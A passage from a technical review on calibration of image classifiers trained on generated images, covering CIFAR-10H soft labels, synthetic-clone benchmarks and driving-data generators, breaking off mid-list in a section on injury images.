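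For CIFAR-10H, the researchers fitted the corrections on half of the images and tested them on the other half. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they drew one label at random from each image's votes, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 Vision Transformer, were 97.3% and 98.1% accurate on the usual labels.

| Correction | Labels available to the correction | ECE, ResNet-50 (%) | ECE, ViT-B/16 (%) |
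|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.97 | 4.99 |
| Temperature scaling | Majority label | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Temperature scaling with softened labels | Majority label | 1.57 | 2.37 |
| Temperature scaling | One person's label per image | 1.45 | 0.81 |
| Temperature scaling | All votes | 1.51 | 0.85 |

The largest drop in ECE for the ResNet-50, from 4.29% to 1.57%, came from a method that uses no information about how people voted. The method takes some probability away from each majority label and spreads it evenly over the ten classes. It sets the amount from the model's average uncertainty about the majority label. This raised the ResNet-50's temperature from 2.03 to 3.08, close to the 3.18 chosen using all the votes. But a model's uncertainty can be a poor estimate of people's uncertainty. For a skin-lesion classifier tested against simulated dermatologists, the method chose a temperature of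 3.98, compared with 2.68 chosen using the votes, and the ECE fell only from 17.04% to 15.49%.

One label per image was enough for the correction because a temperature is a single number, and random variation in the labels averages out over 5,000 images. A single label per image would not be enough to identify the ambiguous images.

The ECE figures in the table average over all images, so, like any ECE, they can hide miscalibration on the ambiguous ones. When Tao and colleagues grouped images by the entropy of people's votes, the gap between the model's confidence and the share of people who agreed with it grew with entropy in all three dataset-model combinations they plotted. The plot shows only the size of the gap, not whether confidence was too high or too low.

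### Labels from people and labels from models

Collecting dozens of human answers per image is expensive, but another model can supply the soft labels more cheaply. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) compared human and model labels on handwritten digits and on a set of generated ambiguous digits. The generated images came from blending the internal codes of two digits, and their original labels came from a digit classifier. Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and collected about six people's answers per image. The majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and about 33% of the generated ones.

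They then trained small networks on each kind of label and measured the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between people's answers and the networks' probabilities. This is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value, so it is zero when the two match exactly. On generated digits that people disagreed about, one network, LeNet, had a divergence of 1.61 after training on the model's labels, 0.91 after training on majority labels and 0.48 after training on people's soft labels. On digits that everyone agreed about, majority and soft labels gave almost the same divergence, 0.27 and 0.26.

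Which of two LeNets was more accurate on the disputed generated digits depended on the test labels. Against the original model-made labels, the LeNet trained on those labels was 88% accurate, and the one trained on people's soft labels was 59% accurate. Against people's majority answers, the figures were 56% and 65%. A test of overconfidence that took its labels from a classifier could go wrong in the same way, especially if that classifier is overconfident on ambiguous images. The model-made labels in this experiment came from one method, though, and a better method might produce labels closer to people's judgments.

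### What a test of the claim needs

A test of the claim should start with real photographs that many people have labelled, sorted into groups by how much those people disagreed. For each group, researchers can calculate

signed gap = average of (model's confidence − share of people who chose the model's answer)

A positive gap means overconfidence. Each group has its own average, so the clear images can't cancel out the ambiguous ones the way they did in the first example.

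The signed gap covers only the top answer, so the test also needs a score for all the probabilities. Let p_k be the model's probability for class k and π_k the share of people who chose it. Log loss is −Σ π_k ln p_k, the cross-entropy used above, and the Brier score is Σ (p_k − π_k)². Both are *proper scores*, which means a model scores best when its probabilities match people's shares exactly. The table compares three detectors on the van at dusk, assuming people's answers split 60:30:10 between cyclist, pedestrian and parked bicycle.

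| Detector's probabilities | Signed gap | Brier score | Log loss against all answers | Log loss against the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.12 | 0.51 |
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | +0.37 | 0.22 | 1.65 | 0.03 |

Both proper scores reveal the second detector's mistake about pedestrians, but the signed gap does not. Log loss against the majority label ranks the overconfident detector best by a wide margin.

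The test would compare two classifiers of the same design, one trained on photographs and one on generated images. If the claim is right, the difference between their gaps will grow as people disagree more about the images. If the classifier trained on generated images instead had a gap that was larger by the same amount on clear and ambiguous images, a general cause such as unfamiliar texture would be the likelier explanation.

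Researchers should not use the same votes to sort images by disagreement and to score the model. Some images land in the high-disagreement group partly because a few people made mistakes by chance, and scoring against those same votes makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. With 51 votes per image, researchers can sort with about half and score with the rest.

### Limits of human votes

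People also disagree because they are careless. If 2% of the answers to a clear photograph were random clicks among ten classes, about 98.2% of people would choose the right one, and a model that was rightly 99.9% sure would look overconfident by 1.7 points. That error is too small to explain a gap of 36 points, but it is as large as the ECE that remained after the best corrections on CIFAR-10H. Some of the 4 to 5% ECE before correction may come from networks that were surer about clear images than hurried annotators were. The "unsure" option that Pavlovic and colleagues offered helps identify careless answers, because a stray answer on an image that nobody marked "unsure" is probably a slip.

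Votes measure what people see, which may not be what is there. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that if someone meant to write a 7, the digit is a 7 even if most readers take it for a 1. Fifty people could likewise agree that a shape behind a van is a pedestrian even though similar scenes usually contain a cyclist.

CIFAR-10H images are also ambiguous for different reasons than road scenes. Shrinking a photograph to 32 pixels removes detail from the whole picture, while a parked van hides most of a cyclist but leaves the visible part of the wheel fairly sharp. The digits involve no occlusion. A classifier with the right confidence on blurred thumbnails could still be overconfident about partly hidden cyclists, so a test of driving detectors needs its own images. For some of them, a later frame would show what was behind the van, and researchers could then compare the detector's confidence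 with how often a cyclist was there.

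## Are models trained on generated images overconfident on difficult real images?

In a benchmark by Singh and colleagues, classifiers trained only on generated images seem to be badly calibrated on real photographs. Models that learn to match generated images with captions do nearly as well as those trained on photographs. This benchmark comes closest to testing whether generated images make models overconfident on ambiguous real inputs, but its test images aren't sorted by how much people disagree about them.

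They ran the same tests on models that other research groups had already trained. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained SynResNet50, and Fan and colleagues trained SynViT-B and SynCLIP.

| Clone | Generated training images | What it learned to do | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs (%) | Accuracy of a counterpart trained on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynResNet50 | 1.2 million | Assign class labels | 42.9 | 80.1 (ResNet-50) |
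| SynViT-B | 16 million | Assign class labels | 51.0 | 76.8 (ViT-B) |
| SynCLIP | 371 million | Match pictures with captions | 55.1 | 68.3 (CLIP) |
| SynCLR | 600 million | Group pictures made from the same caption | 80.5 | 76.7 (MOCOv3) |

SynCLR learns without class labels, so it needs an added final layer to turn its features into ImageNet class scores. Singh and colleagues trained that layer on real ImageNet photographs. SynCLR's confidence therefore comes from photographs, including any ambiguous ones in ImageNet, and its good results barely test whether training on generated images causes overconfidence. They suggest, however, that features learned from generated images can support sensible confidence once the final layer has been trained on real ones.

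### Calibration on ImageNet and its harder variants

Singh and colleagues computed the ECE with 20 bins on three sets of real images: the ordinary ImageNet test set; ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes; and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. They concluded that the clones were mostly well calibrated on ImageNet and to some extent on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A every model did badly, but models trained on photographs were generally better calibrated than the clones.

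Their explanation is that image generators learn from the web, where ordinary photographs and cartoons are common and pictures like those in ImageNet-A are rare.

However, they list calibration in their summary of findings among the measures on which supervised clones lag behind. The two statements agree if "mostly" refers to SynCLR and SynCLIP. Figures from a separate experiment, in which they compared versions of SynViT-B trained on different numbers of images generated from different prompts, support the summary.

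| Prompts | Training images | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1 million | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Class name only | 16 million | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Standard phrases such as "high-quality photo of" a class | 1 million | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Standard phrases such as "high-quality photo of" a class | 16 million | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Class name and a caption | 1 million | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
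| Class name and a caption | 16 million | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

ECE ignores the direction of the error, so an ECE of 0.28 could mean too much confidence or too little. The last column, which is not in the benchmark, helps to tell which. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. In that case, every version had an average confidence of about 0.75 to 0.80, while accuracy ranged from 44% to 60%. If the models were instead underconfident in every bin, their average confidence would have ranged from 0.11 to 0.44. A nearly constant confidence seems more plausible, so these clones were probably overconfident. Singh and colleagues don't name the test set for these ECE figures, but the accuracies match their ImageNet results.

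Captions lowered the ECE far more than extra images did. They also made the clone more accurate, but if its calibration error reflects overconfidence, its average confidence hardly changed, from 0.79 with class names to 0.76 with captions at 16 million images. This is weak support for the idea that more varied training images teach a model when to be unsure.

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got wrong. This puts models trained on photographs at a disadvantage, since similar networks tend to make similar mistakes, yet they were still better calibrated than the clones. But most of these photographs are difficult for networks without being ambiguous. People can easily name the object in them, so 0.97 would be a reasonable confidence for a person. A model that gets nearly all of them wrong has an ECE about equal to its average confidence. The result therefore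 suggests that clones are overconfident on unusual photographs, but gives little evidence of how they would treat ambiguous ones, such as a half-hidden cyclist.

### Unfamiliar objects and damaged photographs

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the models were less confident on photographs outside the ImageNet classes. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph from the ImageNet classes gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen one from outside them. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

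| Model | Scenes (SUN397) | Scenes (Places365) | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| SynResNet50 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ViT-B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| SynViT-B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| CLIP | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| SynCLIP | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| MOCOv3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SynCLR | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

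Both supervised clones did clearly worse than their counterparts, even though SynViT-B was trained on more than ten times as many images as ViT-B. SynCLR did about as well as models trained on photographs, though the same reservation about its final layer applies.

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks images. A clone that gave familiar and unfamiliar photographs the same modest confidence would score 0.5 without being overconfident on any of them. The supervised clones' low scores are therefore consistent with overconfidence but don't establish it.

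The choice of unfamiliar images may also have put SynCLIP at a disadvantage. The prompts for its training images combined each concept with a random location from the Places365 list, so it had already trained on generated versions of those scenes with other things in them. This could explain why SynCLIP scored below CLIP on both sets of scenes but above it on plants and animals. It doesn't explain the results for SynResNet50, whose largest loss was on plants and animals.

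Blur, fog and poor focus are closer to the kinds of difficulty the claim describes. Singh and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs in ten such ways and measured accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs kept 66% of its original accuracy on average, while its clone trained on generated images kept 34%. With one kind of motion blur, the ResNet-50 was right 47.6% of the time and the clone 5.6%. Singh and colleagues point out that real training sets already contain photographs with these faults, while generated sets currently don't.

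The clone classified only about 6% of the blurred photographs correctly, so to be calibrated it would need an average confidence of about 0.06 on them. Its confidence is very unlikely to have fallen that low unless it recognised almost nothing in them, but Singh and colleagues report only accuracy for these images. A ResNet-50 still classified nearly half of the photographs correctly, so they weren't hopelessly ambiguous.

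Not every kind of difficulty hurts clones more than models trained on real images. In a test of objects in unusual settings, such as an aeroplane in a forest, SynResNet50 kept 44% of its accuracy on photographs with two unusual attributes, against 39% for the ResNet-50. A prompt can easily put an object somewhere odd, whereas developers train generators to avoid badly focused pictures.

### Differences in training method

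The clones and public-library models that Singh and colleagues compared may have differed in training method as well as in training images. Training method can change a network's calibration a great deal. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lists results for many training methods on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary cross-entropy had an accuracy of 77.8% and an ECE of 0.136. Label smoothing gave 76.5% and 0.067, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right, gave 76.4% and 0.028.

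All three cases used the same photographs, so the training method alone changed the ECE by 11 points and the accuracy by less than two. A clone trained with one method and a baseline trained with another could differ by that much even if their training pictures were equally good. One hint of such a difference is that the baseline ResNet-50 in the benchmark of Singh and colleagues has an accuracy of 80.1%, about four points above what the same design reaches with an older standard method.

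The large difference in accuracy is also a problem because a classifier that is right on 43% of photographs has much more room to be overconfident than one that is right on 80%. The same applies to the classifiers that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained. Their Qwen-Image classifier was right on 9.9% of photographs, so an average confidence of 0.5 would have made it overconfident by 40 points. Any such overconfidence would affect clear photographs as well as ambiguous ones, but the claim is true only if it is worse on ambiguous ones.

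### Generated images that improved confidence

Generated pictures can also improve calibration, especially when developers mix them with real ones. Singh and colleagues compared CLIP models trained on the same total number of pictures, which were either real, generated or a random mixture of the two.

| Training images | Real: accuracy, ECE | Generated: accuracy, ECE | Mixture: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
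| 64 million | 0.55, 0.22 | 0.47, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.16 |
| 128 million | 0.60, 0.19 | 0.51, 0.20 | 0.62, 0.13 |
| 256 million | 0.65, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.65, 0.11 |
| 371 million | 0.66, 0.14 | 0.55, 0.16 | 0.66, 0.11 |

The models trained only on generated images were slightly worse calibrated than those trained only on real images at every size. Models trained on mixtures were better calibrated than both, although each mixture contained fewer real images than the real-only set it was compared with. At the largest size, the mixture gave the same accuracy as the real-only set and a lower ECE, so higher accuracy can't explain its better calibration.

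Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, offer a possible reason why mixing real and generated images helps. They show that test error should fall and then rise as the share of generated data grows, because generated data make training more stable but also pull the model away from the real distribution. They confirmed this pattern on CIFAR-10 and on brain scans. Their results are about error, and calibration may not follow the same pattern, though it might, judging by the CLIP figures.

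Luo and colleagues added ordinary generated pictures of single CIFAR-100 classes, with hard labels, to a supervised classifier's real training set. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.108, against 0.129 without the generated pictures, and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. Their main results list the 0.129 figure under a larger network, ResNet-101, and give 0.136 for ResNet-50, which would make the improvement slightly larger. The best correcting temperature fell only from 1.6 to 1.5, so the generated pictures did not increase overconfidence, but most of it remained.

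In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023) added a random amount of noise to each real training photograph and used a diffusion model to remove it in a single step. The resulting pictures ranged from nearly perfect to unrecognisable, and each kept its original label. A network trained this way learned to be less confident when detail was missing. Networks trained without such pictures gave some classes more probability than others even when the picture came from pure noise and contained no information about any class.

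The spoiled pictures also helped a ResNet-50 detect unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet classes. Its AUROC, averaged over four detection methods, rose slightly from 0.782 to 0.796, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 76.2% to 76.0%.

According to Sastry and colleagues, the wrong labels did no harm because a label was most likely to be wrong when the picture was visibly poor, so the network could learn to lower its confidence on poor pictures only. A process that changed the class while keeping the picture sharp would give the network no such cue and would make it less confident on all pictures. Modern text-to-image generators, by contrast, make sharp pictures almost every time, so a classifier trained on them sees few poor ones from which it could learn to lower its confidence.

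Studies of text have found that synthetic data can improve or worsen calibration. *Fill In The Gaps* (2024) reports that adding synthetic text equal to 7 to 18% of the training set cut the ECE by 21 to 33%. The researchers aimed the new text at the confidence bins with the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy on a validation set. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that language models trained on synthetic text lost calibration before they lost accuracy. Text classifiers have no equivalent of occlusion, so neither result is strong evidence about images, but the second is a reason to measure calibration even when a clone's accuracy looks fine.

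### Other causes of overconfidence

If a clone turns out to be overconfident on ambiguous photographs, the shortage of ambiguous training images would be one of several possible explanations.

All photographs may differ from the training data of a model trained on generated images. Generated images have slightly wrong textures, and a network can pick up differences that people miss. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) found that classifiers consistently distinguished photographs from the output of leading diffusion models. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that photographs and generated images seem to have mostly separate distributions. It also found that a classifier trained on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled photographs did poorly on photographs, a problem that no check using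 only generated images would have revealed.

Ordinary training isn't designed to mislead, and in the same study, models with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on photographs. But a calibration temperature chosen using generated validation images may not suit real ones.

Clones may rely on texture less than this suggests. Singh and colleagues tested the models on about 1,200 images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and the clones tended to rely on shape more than models trained on photographs did. The researchers suggest that generated images vary in shape but lack variety in texture.

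Occasional wrong labels lower a classifier's confidence, but consistent mislabeling can raise it. If a generator draws butterflies every time the prompt is "papillon", a dog breed, the classifier learns to confidently label butterflies as dogs and never sees the real dog. It will then confidently misclassify even clear photographs.

The training method is another possible cause, since plain cross-entropy with hard labels made a ResNet-50 overconfident on CIFAR-100 with real photographs alone.

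### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate these causes by training the same network on six sets of pictures:

- photographs as collected;
- only those photographs whose labels nearly everyone agreed on;
- pictures generated at guidance scales of 1, 2, 4 and 7.5, which make up the other four sets.

All six networks would then be tested on the same real images, grouped by how much people disagreed about them. The main measurement would be the signed gap for each group.

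The generator should be a diffusion model trained on the first set of photographs. The generated pictures would then have the same subjects and classes as the real ones, and the set with w = 1 would contain the generator's faulty textures without the effect of guidance. A text-to-image generator would be a poor choice because Stable Diffusion's pictures are largely incoherent at w = 1.

The second set requires votes on both the training and test photographs. CIFAR-10H covers only 10,000 test photographs, so researchers would have to collect more votes. The galaxy pictures that Aitchison used are a convenient place to start because each already has about 50 volunteers' answers.

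A comparison of real-only and augmented models should change only the training images. Saba et al. (2026) argue that a fair comparison gives both models the same regularisation and the same correction after training, and they advise against relying on a single expected calibration error (ECE). Each training set should have the same number of pictures per class, and each network should be trained several times from different random starting points. The temperature should be fitted on held-out photographs labelled with individual people's answers, since majority labels would make it too low.

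Suppose guidance multiplies the log-odds by w, as the idealised formula predicts. On photographs that people split 60:40 on, networks trained on ordinary photographs or on images generated with w = 1 should have a confidence of 0.60. Networks trained on images generated with higher w should be more confident, reaching 0.95 at w = 7.5. A network trained only on photographs whose labels three people agreed on should have a confidence of 0.77. On photographs that people split 99:1 on, no training set could make a network's confidence exceed the share of people who chose the more common label by more than 0.01.

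The other causes lead to different patterns.

| Cause | Training sets that should show overconfidence | Test images it should affect | Would one temperature repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening by guidance | Generated sets with w above 1, more as w rises, and high-agreement photographs | Those that people dispute | Yes, with a temperature close to w |
| Extrapolation across a gap between classes | High-agreement photographs and generated sets with high w | Those that people dispute, with repeated training runs giving different answers | No |
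| Texture and general unfamiliarity | All generated sets, including w = 1 | All, including those that everyone agrees on | Partly, if researchers fit it on photographs |
| Consistently wrong labels | Generated sets, probably most at w = 1 | Clear images of particular classes | No |
| Training method | All six | All | Largely, in tests on real photographs |

Temperature scaling can help distinguish sharpening from extrapolation. A network sharpened at w = 4 has a confidence above 0.999 on photographs with a 99:1 split and 0.84 on those with a 60:40 split, and a temperature of 4 restores these to 0.99 and 0.60. If a network that had no training pictures between the classes gives both groups 0.97, the temperature that lowers the 60:40 photographs to 0.60 (about 8.6) also lowers the 99:1 photographs to 0.60, when their confidence should be 0.99.

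A successful correction wouldn't rule out texture, because lowering confidence on every input also helps a network to which all photographs are unfamiliar. The value of the temperature is better evidence. If sharpening causes the overconfidence, the temperature should be near 1 at w = 1 and rise roughly in proportion to w, perhaps faster, since real samplers narrow the classes more than the formula does. If texture damage is the cause, the temperature should be well above 1 even at w = 1. It could rise further with w, because strong guidance also distorts colours and textures, but the gap on unanimous photographs should then rise too.

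Comparing a network trained on high-agreement photographs with one trained on unguided generated pictures (w = 1) would help most to answer this question. High-agreement photographs have natural textures but lack ambiguous cases, while unguided pictures have the generator's textures but keep roughly the original share of ambiguous cases. If only the network trained on high-agreement photographs is overconfident on disputed images, the lack of ambiguous cases is enough to cause overconfidence. If instead only the network trained on unguided pictures is overconfident, something else about generated pictures is responsible, and generating more ambiguous ones would probably not help much.

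## What is known for vehicles and robots?

Cameras on cars regularly record people whom nobody could identify with certainty, because bad weather, blur, low contrast, distance and obstructions remove visual detail. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) argues that footage from a moving vehicle will always contain such cases.

Labelling rules add more ambiguity. Guides for road datasets commonly count a person as a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground, and otherwise as a rider. A cyclist who puts a foot down at a red light is therefore labelled a pedestrian, and when a parked van hides both feet, annotators can't apply the rule. Adding rules for such cases helps only up to a point, because annotators forget parts of a long guide and make more mistakes.

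### Road images that annotators dispute

Schwirten and colleagues score an object's ambiguity from annotators' answers to one question, whether the object is a human being. Annotators can answer "yes", "no" or that they can't tell.

ambiguity = 1 − d · 2 · |y − ½|

Here d is the share of annotators who gave a definite answer, and y is the share of "yes" among the definite answers. The score is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer. It is 1 when the definite answers split evenly, or when nobody gives one. If six of ten annotators answer "yes", two answer "no" and two can't tell, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.6.

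The question does not measure confusion between kinds of road user. If annotators' answers in the van-at-dusk example matched its 60:30:10 split between cyclist, pedestrian and parked bicycle, nine in ten would see a human being. The score would then be only 0.2, even though annotators would often disagree about whether to label the person a rider or a pedestrian.

The evidence here doesn't establish how often annotators of road scenes disagree. Schwirten and colleagues used EuroCity Persons, a collection of street scenes published with one label for each person pictured, so they had a model predict how a group of annotators would have answered. Their evidence that the model predicts well comes from an unpublished manuscript.

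They then trained the same type of detector twice, once on everyone labelled in the dataset and once without the people who scored 0.65 or higher. This is close to one arm of the experiment proposed in the previous section, because it removes disputed cases from real photographs without changing texture. The detector trained without the ambiguous people raised fewer false alarms. It also missed slightly more people, and the increase was largest among those who were 40 to 80% hidden. On the benchmark's main score, which combines missed people with false alarms over a range of confidence thresholds, it did better on every test group except the heavily hidden one. Schwirten and colleagues explain that hidden people are more often ambiguous, so removing ambiguous people removes a disproportionate number of hidden ones.

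This result resembles the case in which a detector discards the half-hidden cyclist's box early. If training treated the removed people as background, the detector saw many ambiguous shapes labelled as not being people. That would explain both the fewer false alarms and the extra misses, and would make the detector overconfident that the road was clear. A generated training set might contain no such shapes, in which case the detector would have to extrapolate. Schwirten and colleagues measured errors but not calibration, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the detector's confidence was also wrong.

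### From class names to scene layouts

Developers who generate driving data usually tell the generator where everything in the scene is, rather than prompting it with only a class name. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline from the chip company NVIDIA. To build its generator, the team took a *world foundation model*, a large video generator trained to produce plausible scenes of the physical world, and trained it further on about 20,000 hours of driving video.

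The pipeline starts from a recorded drive. Software draws the lane lines, road edges, traffic lights and a 3D box for each vehicle and person as the car's camera would have seen them. The generator then turns the drawing into a realistic video. A language model rewrites the caption to change the weather or the time of day, with instructions to keep everything else the same. One recorded drive can become seven clips: morning, golden hour, night, sun, rain, snow and fog.

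The layout comes from a real drive, so the clutter and lines of sight do too. If a rider's box was behind a van's box in the recording, it is behind the van's box in all seven clips. A generator prompted with "cyclist" doesn't have this constraint and can put the rider in the middle of an empty road.

The layout doesn't fix how the generator draws the hidden rider, though, and guidance may still favour clear images. Dream4Drive, the driving generator in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), uses classifier-free guidance. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary guidance often oversaturates pictures. This guidance also shifted the distances in generated scans from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, so the team switched to a modified form for lidar.

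In the idealised formula, guidance favours images from which a viewer could work out the request. If the request is a layout and the van completely hides the rider, the image gives no information about the rider's box. Guidance should therefore make such images rarer, and images that show a recognisable helmet or wheel more common. The van's own box limits this effect.

A generator may also leave out a faint, distant pedestrian, so that the box from the recording labels an empty patch of road as a person. Training on such images would teach a detector to detect people who aren't there, whereas drawing hidden people too clearly would make its probabilities too sharp.

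The published tests don't show which mistake is more common. To check whether M4World follows instructions for individual objects, Cheng and colleagues cut each object out of the generated video and asked a model that can interpret images yes-or-no questions about it. They kept only cut-outs whose shorter side exceeded 100 pixels, and one of the questions was "Is this object clearly discernible?" The size limit excludes distant pedestrians, and an accurate image of a rider obscured by a van would score lower.

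The filter in the NVIDIA pipeline has a similar bias. A second model checks each clip and rejects it if it contains visible faults, and the first fault on its list is an object that disappears. A cyclist who rides behind a van also disappears for a moment, so the filter could reject some faithful clips. It can't have rejected many, because it discarded only 3% of all clips.

Dream4Drive edits recorded scenes by inserting 3D models of vehicles, pedestrians and other objects. Zeng and colleagues build each model from a picture of a real object. When something hides part of that object, an image generator fills in the missing sides so that the inserted model is complete.

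They also tested how the distance of the inserted objects from the car affected a detector trained on the resulting scenes. Mean average precision, which averages the detection score over all classes, was 39.7 with objects inserted close to the car, 40.3 at middle distance and 40.5 far away. They think close objects did worse because those objects blocked the camera's view and interfered with what the detector learned about everything behind them. The differences are under one point, and training on scenes with blocked views could lower average precision while still improving the detector's confidence on hidden objects.

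This would be easier to check directly here than for images generated from class-name prompts, because every clip made from a recording has a real counterpart with the same bounding boxes. Researchers could generate clips with the original weather and show annotators the real and generated versions of each half-hidden person. If the generated versions had lower ambiguity scores, the generator would be drawing half-hidden people too clearly.

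### What the driving experiments measured

Zeng and colleagues found that much of the reported benefit of generated driving data came from longer training. Earlier studies usually trained a detector on generated data and then on real data, so it trained for twice as long as the real-only detector they compared it with. On nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives, a detector trained only on real data scored a mean average precision of 34.5 after the usual number of passes through the data and 38.4 after twice as many. Detectors trained on the longer schedule with data from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1, which is better than the real-only detector on the usual schedule but worse than the real-only detector on the longer one.

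Dream4Drive added 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones and reached a score of 38.7 on the longer schedule, a gain of 0.3 points. The gains were larger with higher-resolution images.

| Training length | Real data only | Real data plus 3D models pasted in without a generator | Real data plus Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

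The advantage over real data fell from 4.6 points to 1.4 with longer training. Most of the 4.6 points came from buses, lorries and construction vehicles, which are large and fairly easy to see, so the table is weak evidence about half-hidden cyclists.

The same problem affects some of the NVIDIA results. Ren and colleagues added up to one generated clip for each real clip and apparently did not reduce the number of passes over the data, so a detector trained with generated clips would have taken up to twice as many training steps. Their lane detection test includes a useful control, in which image filters add artificial rain, fog or darkness to real frames. The table below gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for detectors trained on 2,000 real clips. Where a row includes filtered or generated clips, there are 2,000 of them.

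| Training clips | All test clips | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Real and filtered | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| Real and generated | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

The filters, together with any extra training steps, accounted for about a third to just over half of each gain, and the generator accounted for the rest. With 20,000 real clips instead of 2,000, the improvement in fog shrank to 2.4%. Generated clips also improved vehicle detection in camera images, from 0.299 to 0.337 on a version of average precision that tolerates errors in distance. However, that test had no filter control and left out pedestrians and cyclists.

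In one experiment, they trained a model to predict the path a car should take, and added a small number of generated clips based on recordings of pedestrians, cyclists and sharp left turns. When the generated clips amounted to 2% of the real ones, the average error of the predicted path on clips with vulnerable road users fell from 0.774 to 0.692, and the error across all clips hardly changed. Rain, fog and night hide detail in a picture, so these clips may have included some ambiguous people. However, the path error doesn't measure how confident the model was about what was in the scene.

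M4World produced the largest single gain, on an object that is rare but easy to recognise. A large collection may contain fewer than five clips of a given rare object, so Cheng and colleagues adjusted their generator separately for each object, using half rare and half ordinary clips. Adding 500 generated clips of lorries hauling trees to 50,000 real clips raised the detector's recall on these lorries from 1.0% to 69.7%, while its mean average precision on the regular test set barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%. Like the velomobile, such a lorry is unfamiliar but not ambiguous, so the experiment shows only that generated clips can supply examples of an unfamiliar object.

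In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the front view, the most informative part of each scene, real. Many recordings of rare events come from a single dashcam, but driving models often need several cameras, so their generator uses the front view to produce the missing side and rear views. The driving model they trained uses the original front view, an enlarged crop of it, and two generated side views. A cyclist half hidden straight ahead therefore appears as the dashcam recorded him, and only the side views are generated.

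The driving model was tested in a simulator that responds to its actions, so one mistake can lead to another. The test covered 53 rare events, including work zones, unusual vehicles, cyclists and complicated junctions. Before further training, the model had an average score of 0.534 and collided in 58.8% of cases. After training that included clips with generated side views, it scored 0.748 and had no collisions. After training that included clips with real side views, it scored 0.764, also with no collisions.

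Most of that improvement didn't depend on generated images. The model appears to have reached 0.716, with collisions in 11.1% of cases, after further training on 10,000 randomly chosen real drives alone. The collision rate was 5.6% after clips from a second source were added, but the remaining difference may rest on very few events, because the two rates correspond to two collisions and one collision in 18 cases. The test images were rendered from 3D reconstructions of recorded drives, not taken by a camera.

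The main results of these four studies are average precision, F1 scores, recall, path error and collision rates, none of which measures confidence or calibration. Average precision can't reveal sharpening because it depends only on how a detector ranks its detections. If a detector scores each class separately and guidance multiplied all its log-odds by four, a rider scored at 0.6 would move to 0.84 and one at 0.9 to above 0.999, but their order and the average precision would stay the same. A generated dataset could therefore raise a detector's average precision while making it more overconfident.

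A March 2026 survey of driving world models warns that unfiltered synthetic data can harm calibration, and that the field lacks standard protocols for evaluating such data. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the metrics these studies chose.

### Generated images of injuries

Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether generated images are easier than real ones, in a study of robots that look for injured people after a disaster. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, they trained classifiers to recognise severe bleeding and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs. Pictures of real casualties are scarce, so they photographed actors and medical manikins with make-up wounds. Four hours of work with manikins typically gave 8 to 16 usable images.

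They began with 566 images and removed those with ambiguous labels or poor quality, which left 362 images of 211 subjects. They set aside about 30% of the subjects for testing and used seven methods to generate more training images from the rest:

- Img2Img, which adds noise to a photograph and removes it again to produce a variation;
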